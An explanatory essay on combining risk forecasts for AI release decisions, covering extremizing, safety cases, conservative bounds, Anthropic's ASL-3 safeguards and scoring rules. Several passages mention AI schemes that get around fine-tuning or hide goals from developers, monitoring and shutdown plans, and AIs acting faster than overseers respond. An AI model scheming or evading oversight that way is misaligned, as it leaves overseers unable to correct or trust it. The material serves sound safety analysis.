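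*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 participants, and the two years covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and people could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. They also varied how much forecasters could see of one another's work, from nothing to full discussion in a team. In the second year, they put the 60 best performers from the first year into elite teams of "superforecasters".

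The table gives some of the second-year Brier scores, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, for questions open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

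These are large gains, but none of them came from extremizing. They are average scores for individual forecasters, before any formula pooled their answers.

Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, tested formulas that gave more weight to people who scored well on intelligence and knowledge tests, reduced the weight of older forecasts, and pushed the averaged forecast away from one half. The push helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. They used a factor of 3 to 4 and applied it after averaging. Pushing each person's forecast before averaging did much worse. Taking the median came a close second to their best method, so it is worth considering before adopting a formula whose parameter people could dispute.

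Extremizing shouldn't help forecasters who already share all their information. Ungar and colleagues wrote that if everyone gives the same forecast, arguably no extremizing is needed. Yet they got their best results by weighting team members' forecasts, discounting older ones and extremizing the result. The team members had discussed the questions, but their discussions probably left much information unshared or left their forecasts too cautious. A release committee can't assume that its own panel is like those teams.

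In Sevilla's Metaculus comparison, extremizing the averaged log odds by a factor of 1.55 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. Sevilla chose 1.55 because it was close to the best fit for the same questions, but Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, chosen without looking at the outcomes, also scored 0.111. The score improved further, to 0.106, when Sevilla pushed forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that turned out to be "yes", instead of 50%.

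Sevilla admits that nobody knew the 36% base rate in advance, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time. Still, moving the reference point from one half to the base rate added as much improvement as extremizing itself had, even though 36% is not far from one half.

### Extreme compared with what?

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that extremizing requires choosing a pivot, the point to push the forecast away from, as well as how far to push it. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the pivot should be the base rate. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from the base rate. If the pivot were 50%, the 40% forecast would count as less extreme.

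An uninformed forecaster should give the base rate, which is 10% for rain in Phoenix and presumably far below 50% for serious harm from a new model. If modesty pulls forecasts toward the base rate, the correction has to push them away from it. The usual argument for pushing them away from 50% instead is that uninformed people say 50%. Ungar and colleagues reasoned that if half the panel knows nothing and says 50%, the average will be too close to 50%.

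Changing the coin example shows how much this matters. Suppose the basket holds 1,000 coins, only one of which has two heads. Two people see different flips of the drawn coin, both heads, and each correctly gives a 0.2% chance that it is the two-headed coin. The right pooled answer is 0.4%, since their evidence points the same way. Extremizing by a factor of 2 away from the base rate gives exactly that. Extremizing by a factor of 2 away from one half gives 0.0004%, which is about a thousand times too low and far below the 0.1% base rate, even though both flips were evidence for the two-headed coin.

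Even with the right pivot, pushing outward can be wrong. Lichtendahl and colleagues show why with an example about loans. Two experts initially consider every possible default rate equally likely, so they give the next loan a 50% chance of default. Each then sees the outcomes of two past loans. Expert 1 sees two defaults and says 75%. Expert 2 sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The average is 62.5%.

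If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right pooled forecast is 66.7%. That's further from 50% than the average, so extremizing is correct. But if two of those defaults were the same loan, there were only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%. That's closer to 50% than the average, so the committee should move the average toward the base rate, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing.

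*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the published version of their paper, tested a pooling method that could make the average forecast more or less extreme. On several public data sets, it made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. In the earlier version's two tests, on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, the "experts" were three machine-learning models trained on the same data. People might share less information than those models did, though evaluators who all read the same test report on a new model may share nearly as much.

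### Moving a pooled 3%

Suppose a panel's pooled forecast is 3%. With a 1% threshold, the committee refuses the release. Someone then suggests extremizing by a factor of 1.5, a modest choice by the standards of the tournaments. The general formula is

new log odds = log odds of the reference point + a × (pooled log odds − log odds of the reference point)

and the result depends heavily on the reference point:

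| Reference point | 3% becomes | Decision at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54% | Release |
| 36% | 0.72% | Release |
| 10% | 1.6% | Refuse |
| 2% | 3.7% | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 14.7% | Refuse |

If the reference point is 50%, its log odds are zero, so the correction simply raises the odds of 3%, about 0.031, to the power 1.5. This gives 0.0054, or 0.54%. If the reference point is a base rate of 0.1%, its log odds are −6.91 and those of 3% are −3.48, a distance of 3.43. Multiplying that distance by 1.5 gives 5.15, and −6.91 + 5.15 = −1.76, or about 14.7%. The two results differ by a factor of 27. The correction turns the refusal into a release only if the reference point is above about 22%, and a committee that thought more than a fifth of comparable models would cause serious harm would be unlikely to look for reasons to release one.

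Routinely extremizing forecasts away from one half implicitly changes the release threshold, as shading them upward does, but extremizing makes release easier. With a factor of 1.5, a pooled forecast has to reach about 4.5% before the extremized one reaches 1%. The committee therefore acts as if a wrong release were about 21 times as bad as a wrong refusal, instead of the 99 times it had settled on. With a factor of 3, the effective threshold is nearly 18% and the ratio is below 5. Geopolitical forecasters could ignore this effect because they were trying to get good scores and had no threshold.

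Raising the forecast to 14.7% is justified if the panelists started from a base rate near 0.1% and found separate reasons for concern. One might have tested the model's hacking ability, another whether it deceives its users, and a third its safeguards. Each would have some evidence that the others lack, so an average would understate what they know together. The committee would refuse the release at 3% anyway, but the higher figure shows that the case isn't marginal. The same correction can also change the decision, as when it raises a pooled 0.5% to 1.1%.

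If the panelists all read the same report, the committee has no reason to go above 3%. The 0.1% base rate is a guess for frontier AI, so a committee that uses it should check whether its answer still holds at 1% or 0.01%.

Lowering the forecast from 3% to 0.54% can also be right, but rarely for the reason people give, which is that "everyone seems fairly sure it's safe, so together we should be surer." That reason holds only if the panelists' separate evidence pushed them below the base rate. If the base rate really is 0.1%, the move goes toward it, which is anti-extremizing. Overlapping evidence could justify that, especially if some panelists were below the base rate and others above it. Squeezed errors could also justify it. If the right answer is 0.54%, and half the panel puts the odds twelve times too high while the other half puts them twelve times too low, the mean is about 3%. The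 committee could then use the median or the geometric mean instead. If the 3% is already a geometric mean, squeezed errors give no reason to lower it again.

The original panel, with nine people at 0.1% and one at 10%, shows how much the pooled forecast depends on what the panelists know. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and everyone's evidence is independent. Then only the tenth person has found evidence that moved them away from the base rate, and adding up the evidence gives exactly 10%, the panel's highest forecast. If the base rate is 2% instead, the nine have each found separate, strongly reassuring evidence, and the sum comes to about two in ten trillion. No sensible committee would believe that about a new AI model. The error is in assuming independence, since nine people who read the same test results don't have nine independent pieces of evidence.

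Powell and colleagues tried to use the forecasts themselves to tell when a dissenting minority deserves more weight. Ordinary extremizing moves the average but can't change the minority's weight in it. Their formula adds a term for how lopsided the forecasts are, and past outcomes determine whether that term favours the minority or the majority. It outperformed competing methods on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions.

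However, the formula would wrongly classify this panel as having an unusually low dissenter. It compares the panel's lopsidedness with that of a standard curve with the same mean and spread, and when the mean is only 1.09%, the standard curve is even more lopsided than the panel. A committee with ten panelists can more simply ask the dissenter what their forecast is based on.

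## The case for rewarding caution

Safety engineers would ask all ten panelists for their reasons and press hardest on the nine who think the model is safe, because in their field the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to operate a dangerous system. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra note in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that most regulations require anyone seeking approval for a critical system to argue in writing that it will do what it must. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

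On this view, nine forecasts of 0.1% aren't enough to justify a release. The nine forecasters have to argue that the model is safe enough, while the tenth only has to find a flaw in their argument that they can't fix.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a tree of claims. Sub-claims support the top claim, which is the one the committee cares about, and evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a case about cyber misuse, starting from a template by Goemans and colleagues. The case's top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". For this to hold, the system must give no real help to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks and pose no risk of new kinds of attack.

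Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. The case therefore relies on a quick response: the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, before the damage passed $1 billion. Monitoring has one day to detect the attack, staff have five to revise the safety case, and the company has one more to shut the system down. These add up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends, so the case includes that assumption as a "side-claim". (Barrett and colleagues invented these details for illustration.)

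A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these steps. Some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on the claim that detection takes a single day. Successful drills support the claim about shutting the system down, but they are weak evidence if executives would hesitate in a real emergency because a shutdown is expensive.

While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The lack of evidence that executives wouldn't hesitate is enough, even if the committee doesn't believe they would. The developer can refute the defeater with better evidence, change the system (for example, by giving an independent body power over shutdowns), or argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

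These rules come from Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording defeaters in red in the case itself and changing them to blue as the developers deal with them.

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they want their system to be safe, and so tend to look for evidence that it is. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people inside and outside the company to find flaws, much as a court hears a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

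### How much a confident claim is worth

Engineers also have a tradition of claiming less than they believe. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but claims only that it fails less than once in 1,000 and treats this weaker claim as certain. They investigate whether this reasoning ever holds.

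Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and won't say anything more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the probability of failure is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference: the assessor takes the worst case among all the beliefs that fit what the expert has said.

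Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a model's chance of causing serious harm is at most 0.1%. Then x is 0.01, y is 0.001 and the bound is 1.099%, so a committee with a 1% threshold refuses to release the model. At 99.1% confidence, the bound is 0.9991% and the committee releases it.

Almost all of the 1.099% comes from the expert's 1% doubt. If the expert had claimed a risk of one in a million with the same 99% confidence, the bound would still be slightly above 1%. Under the geometric mean, one forecast of one in a million could sharply lower a whole panel's estimate, but here it has little effect unless the expert is also extremely confident in it.

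The bound can be far above what the expert believes. If this expert thinks the risk would be about 5% if they're wrong, their overall estimate is at most 0.15%. Bishop and colleagues called the method too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone. Under the method, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 before a rate of one in 1,000 could be treated as certain.

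The method becomes more useful once the system has run without failing. A single success rules out the original worst case, a system that always fails. The new worst case is a failure rate low enough to have produced no failures so far but high enough to matter. The table shows how the bound falls for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.05%.

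| Uses without a failure | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.68% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

In the last column, the worst case after 50 uses is a failure rate of about 2%, because a system with that rate still has a 36% chance of getting through 50 uses without failing. The bound never falls below 0.05%, because in the worst case the system is never better than the expert claimed. The bound can be lower if the expert thinks the system may have no faults. If they put the chance of that at 50%, the bound after 1,000 uses is 0.019%.

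According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), conservative results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as experts specify their beliefs more fully. The margin between the two in effect allows for what the experts leave unspecified.

British regulators reasoned less formally when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A wider review found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware system as a second line of protection. The regulators accepted this weaker claim, which later tests supported with high confidence.

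Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 test demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use and someone would notice every failure. An AI company can easily run a model that many times, but it would have trouble knowing whether its tests resemble what attackers will do.

### Seven parts and 95% confidence

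Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the confidence that the cyber misuse case deserves. This confidence is the probability that the argument supports its claim, which differs from the probability that the model is safe. They compare it to the record of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting a sunny day tomorrow.

They first needed a confidence for each claim at the bottom of the tree. Some claims follow directly from test results, but others need a forecast, such as whether executives would really shut the system down. For the forecasts, they proposed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

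The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. The panel answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final forecast was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers varied least between rounds.

The panel forecast 100 Metaculus questions that were posted after the model's training data ended and whose answers were already known. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those of the Metaculus users and better calibrated. As with the climatological forecaster, good calibration doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

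The panel then estimated how likely it was that each of eight doubts about the cyber misuse case was well founded. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt about shutdowns. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to bring out a model's abilities. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human panels.

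Repeatable answers can still be wrong. The 50 copies of one model all learned from the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence. Some of the doubts are also too vague to forecast. For example, the panel gave a 71% probability to "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", but nobody could later check whether that had happened.

To show how confidence in the parts combines, Barrett and colleagues assumed some numbers for the seven-day response:

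| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the AI offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The steps follow one another without delay | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The product method treats all seven parts as independent and multiplies them, which gives 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each confidence from 1 to get a doubt, then adds up the doubts:

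overall confidence ≥ 1 − sum of the doubts

The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a lower bound that holds whether or not the parts are independent.

They then asked how much confidence each part would need for the fragment to reach 95%. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product method gives

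p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

and the sum of doubts gives

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Both figures are about 99.3% (0.993⁷ is 0.952). Barrett and colleagues expect that level of confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment, and the full case is much larger. If it had 70 parts, 99.3% confidence in each would give 61% overall under the product method and 51% under the sum of doubts.

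Low confidence in a case doesn't mean the model is dangerous. Suppose confidence reaches 95%, and serious harm would follow one time in ten if the argument were wrong. The remaining doubt then adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, which may leave it below a 1% threshold. Under the worst-case assumption of Bishop and colleagues, it adds five points and the committee refuses. So 95% confidence could lead to either decision, depending on how likely serious harm is if the argument is wrong, which neither method estimates.

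Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the totals mean little by themselves, and recommend using them to compare arguments and decide what to work on next. In the example, resolving the doubt about detection raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about shutdowns raises it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that the doubt about detection was more likely to be well founded and easier to investigate, so they would work on it first.

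Many practitioners distrust these numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. A simpler alternative is to count how many of the known defeaters the developers have resolved, such as eight out of ten, but this count doesn't show how much the two unresolved ones matter.

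### Doubts that developers leave open

Work from 2026 suggests that AI safety cases often fall short of these standards. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its AI could not scheme, meaning pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developers. DeepMind listed several doubts about the case but maintained that it would hold in the near future. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers objected that DeepMind neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They recommended asking a developer how confident it is in its top claim, or at least which parts of the case it thinks are weakest.

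*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case about AI agents. The top claim had a target of 1 in 10,000, but nobody had derived this figure or assessed their confidence in it. Another doubt, rated "High" and still unresolved, was that AI may act faster than its overseers can respond.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a defeater without numbers either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Numbers allow for partial doubt, but *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate them to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reason for each doubt, how serious it is and, if someone dismissed it, why.

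### A capability that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic applied the burden of proof in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

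The policy required Anthropic either to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold or to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. The company had to identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and test models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get enough useful help. According to a footnote, there could be a long period when models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk.

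Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some CBRN-related tests, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

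Anthropic also compiled the evidence cautiously. It had tested versions of each model from different points in training, and some did better on weapons tests while others did better on hacking. It gave its decision-makers every score that any version had achieved. This is similar to the maximum pooling rule, but with test results instead of people's forecasts.

Anthropic had other reasons for the safeguards besides the unresolved doubt. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model this way even if it hadn't yet found the protections necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them and to start improving them early.

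Anthropic still released Opus 4 while treating it as dangerous. It added AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about weapons, along with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but these drawbacks are presumably far smaller than those of cancelling the release. Acting on an unresolved doubt is much easier to justify when the drawbacks are this small.

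Anthropic held the safeguards to a less demanding standard. It wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe. It interpreted its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and it rejected the idea that safeguards must be 100% effective, partly because the costs would be disproportionate. Anthropic therefore released the model despite unresolved doubts about the safeguards, although an unresolved doubt about the model had been enough to trigger them.

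### How margins pile up

Caution causes more trouble when several people add it to the same estimate. Suppose one team estimates a 20% chance that a model can help with a certain attack. A second team estimates a 10% chance that, if it can, an attacker gets past the safeguards, and a third estimates a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. The combined risk is 0.2%, which is below the 1% threshold. If each team doubles its figure to be safe, the combined risk becomes 1.6% and the committee refuses to release the model.

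Together the teams have added a factor of eight, though each thinks it has added a factor of two. The committee ends up with a threshold of 0.125%, stricter than the one it chose, as happened with the forecaster who multiplied small risks by ten. Unless the teams mention the doubling, the committee can't tell that its own staff think the risk is 0.2%.

The conservative bound can also hide differences in what experts believe. Suppose two experts assess different models, and each is 99% confident that the risk is at most 0.1%. One thinks the risk would be 5% if they were wrong, and the other thinks it would be 80%. Their overall estimates are at most 0.15% and 0.9%, but both models get the same bound of 1.099%.

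A method that is cautious enough gives the same answer for every model. Under the sum of doubts, any case whose doubts add up to 1 or more gets zero confidence, whether it is weak or just long. Both methods also lower the total each time the developers add a claim they aren't certain of, so a thorough case can score worse than a sketchy one that omits the same doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to correct for this, but then the total depends on another person's judgment.

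Some doubts may be impossible to resolve. Barrett and colleagues found that assessing the remaining risk in the monitoring plan would require estimating how often unknown kinds of attack would escape notice and how much harm they would do, but the plan exists because nobody can foresee those attacks. They also advise telling executives that a risk has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because the more reassuring wording encourages risk-taking. If the number already includes a margin, the recommended wording could push executives further toward refusing release.

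Refusing everything can be the right policy for a committee that knows very little. It was right for the thousand invented models, but only because their base rate of 2% was above the 1% threshold. If only one model in the thousand were harmful, releasing them all would produce a loss of 99, and refusing them all would produce a loss of 999. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wanted to refuse. People who always place it on the developer are making an assumption about the base rate or the losses, and they should state it.

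Even good results may not reassure a pessimistic assessor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers tests whose outcomes may depend on one another. Under some of the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the facts, the assessor takes a long run of successes as a sign that the system is not quite good enough. More successes eventually lower the assessor's confidence, so no amount of successful testing would justify a release.

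### Taking the margins off again

Defenders of caution can reply that most of this damage comes from hidden margins, which experts could disclose. An expert who reports 99% confidence in a risk of at most 0.1% has stated the claim and the doubt separately. The committee can see that most of the 1.099% comes from the doubt, and it can ask the expert what would happen if they were wrong. If the three teams had recorded their doublings, the committee could divide 1.6% by eight to remove them.

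Evidence can then shrink the margin. For example, a single failure-free use lowers Bishop and colleagues' bound from 1.05% to 0.30%. For AI, a "use" would have to be a fair sample of what people will do with the particular model being released. A year without harm from last year's model is mainly evidence about that model. A company that collects evidence by releasing the new model is already taking the risk it wanted to measure.

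Anthropic reduced this problem by keeping the ASL-3 safeguards in place while it continued to test Opus 4. It was also open that the safeguards were a precaution, so nobody had to exaggerate the model's abilities to justify them. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company wrote that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

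But to reach that conclusion, Anthropic would need the evidence it lacked in May 2025. It had also warned that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, so a better model may arrive before Anthropic has an answer. Unless a company decides in advance what evidence would end a provisional measure, it could easily become permanent. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. In several cases, models had seemed to approach its thresholds, but it remained unclear whether they had crossed them.

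## The case for keeping caution out of the forecast

Decision analysts have a simpler remedy for hidden margins, which is to keep them out of the forecast. Forecasters should state the probability they believe, and the people responsible for the decision should allow for one kind of error being worse than the other when they set the release threshold. A forecaster who thinks a wrong release would be catastrophic has a good argument for lowering the threshold but not for raising the probability, because the severity of an outcome doesn't make it more likely.

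Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm but reports 2%, because missing a danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm. The committee has a 1% threshold, so it refuses the release. But it chose that threshold because it considers a wrong release 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the forecaster's adjustment counts the same concern twice. If a wrong refusal has a loss of 1, then at 0.5% the expected loss is 0.495 from releasing and 0.995 from refusing, so by its own standards the committee should have released the model.

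Shading a risk forecast upward errs on the safe side only if the committee doesn't notice. If the committee learns that its forecasters tend to quadruple the risk, it will start dividing their estimates by four. When an honest newcomer then says 2%, the committee will read it as 0.5% and release a model that it should have refused.

### Every score favours some thresholds

Asking for honest probabilities still leaves a choice of how to grade them. Forecasters expect to score best under any proper scoring rule by saying what they believe, but the rules differ greatly in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes. The statistician Schervish explained these differences in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), generalizing a result that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

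Imagine a separate committee for every possible threshold t between 0 and 1. Each one refuses a model if the forecast is above its threshold and releases it otherwise. It loses t for a wrong refusal and 1 − t for a wrong release. For the committee with the 1% threshold, these losses are 0.01 and 0.99, the familiar ratio of 1 to 99. Schervish's result is that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these committees' losses:

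score = ∫ w(t) × (loss of the committee with threshold t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here w(t) is the weight on threshold t, which can't be negative. (The weights needn't add up to 1, so strictly this is a weighted sum.)

Suppose the forecast is f. If the model is harmless, only the committees with thresholds below f made a mistake, by refusing it. If it causes harm, only those with thresholds of f or more made a mistake, by releasing it. This gives

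penalty without harm = ∫ w(t) t dt, for t from 0 to f

penalty with harm = ∫ w(t) (1 − t) dt, for t from f to 1

Setting w(t) to 2 everywhere gives a penalty of f² if no harm follows and (1 − f)² if harm follows, which is the Brier score. Because it weights all thresholds evenly, it barely separates a forecast of 0.1% from one of 3%. Only committees with thresholds between those two numbers would act differently on them, and that interval is 2.9% of the range. If no harm follows, the penalties are 0.000001 and 0.0009. If harm follows, they are 0.998 and 0.941.

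The logarithmic score, the other common choice, has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is much larger near 0 and 1 than in the middle. If harm follows, the penalty is 6.91 for a forecast of 0.1% and 3.51 for a forecast of 3%. If the true risk is 3%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 3% makes the expected Brier score about 3% worse and the expected logarithmic score about 55% worse.

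If a model causes harm, the logarithmic score separates forecasts of one in a million and one in a billion by 6.91, as much as it separates forecasts of 100% and 0.1%, although a committee with a 1% threshold would release the model at either of the two tiny figures. A forecaster who gave that model a 0% chance of causing harm gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the view that anyone who uses this score is making a value judgment, on which wrongly calling something impossible is "an unforgivable sin". By Schervish's result, using the Brier score is also a value judgment. Someone who grades risk forecasts with it gives a 50% threshold as much weight as a 1% threshold, probably without meaning to.

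### Scores for a low threshold

A committee can choose the weights deliberately, and Winkler proposed one way to do so in *Evaluating Probabilities*. Under the usual scores, a calibrated forecaster expects to do worst when the chance is 50%, so in a dry place someone can score well just by always forecasting a low chance of rain. Winkler's asymmetric rules can move this low point to another probability, such as the base rate, which makes scores from wet and dry places easier to compare. He tested one of these rules on a large set of rain forecasts.

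The beta family is more flexible. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe it with the weights

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

When α and β are both 1, this gives the Brier score (up to a constant factor), and when both are 0 it gives the logarithmic score. For positive values, the weights are centred on a threshold of α/(α + β), and they bunch more tightly around it as α + β grows. A committee with a 1% threshold could choose α = 1 and β = 99. After scaling, the penalties are

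without harm: 1 − (1 + 99f)(1 − f)^99

with harm: 99(1 − f)^100

The worst possible penalties are then 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a missed danger, which match the committee's own losses from those errors. If harm follows, a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty of 89.6 and a forecast of 3% receives a penalty of 4.7. If no harm follows, the penalties are 0.005 and 0.81, respectively.

The three forecasters who rated the thousand invented models show the difference this makes. The beta scores in the table are totals across all the models.

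| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Beta score | Cost to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 847 | 980 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 0.0167 | 0.060 | 243 | 260 |
| Falsely sharp | 0.0193 | 0.117 | 1,325 | 1,455 |

Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic and beta scores both put the falsely sharp forecaster last.

This improvement has drawbacks. Nearly all of the falsely sharp forecaster's 1,325 points come from about 14 harmful models. Until one of those turns up, the beta score ranks whoever gives the lowest numbers best, as every proper score does when nothing goes wrong. It also barely changes at high probabilities, so forecasts of 20% and 90% receive practically the same penalty and forecasters have little reason to distinguish a worrying model from an alarming one. Merkle and Steyvers call such scores "practically non-strict". Putting all the weight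 on a single threshold makes this worse, since 0% and 0.9% would then score the same.

Merkle and Steyvers also showed that the choice of score changes how forecasters rank on real questions. Among ten people who forecast the same 21 world events, the person in third place under the Brier score came last under the logarithmic score, because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. In a larger comparison, the average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals under the Brier score, but only 333 under a beta score that emphasized low probabilities. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but did badly when something did. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that beta score, but a committee worried about rare disasters should hesitate to assume that a crowd's good Brier score carries over to such events.

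They found that the exact choice of α and β matters little once α/(α + β) is fixed between 0.2 and 0.8. It can matter a lot outside that range, such as at a 1% threshold. They also mention scores tailored to a decision-maker's stated preferences, but these scores are hard to use when the decision-maker can't state those preferences or when several people rely on the same forecast. Schervish's weights partly address the problem of several users. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) explains that a spike in the weights represents one use of a forecast and several spikes represent a mixture of uses. A company could put one spike at its own threshold and another at a regulator's.

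Recent work makes it easier to pick a score when the costs are only roughly known. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that average over a limited range of thresholds, which addresses the complaint that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds nobody would use. A release committee could, for example, average over thresholds from 0.1% to 5%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the ratio of costs and averages over how common the condition might be, which could suit a committee that knows its costs but not the base rate of dangerous models.

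Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated a system that must either release an answer or pay for a human to review it. When review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, four pooling rules led to the same decisions. When review cost a fifth as much, averaging two independent sources led to a loss of 0.182 per answer, above the minimum of 0.165. Tammet et al. recommend no single score, and plot the losses at every threshold so that readers can look up the loss at their own.

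### Can a forecaster leave values out?

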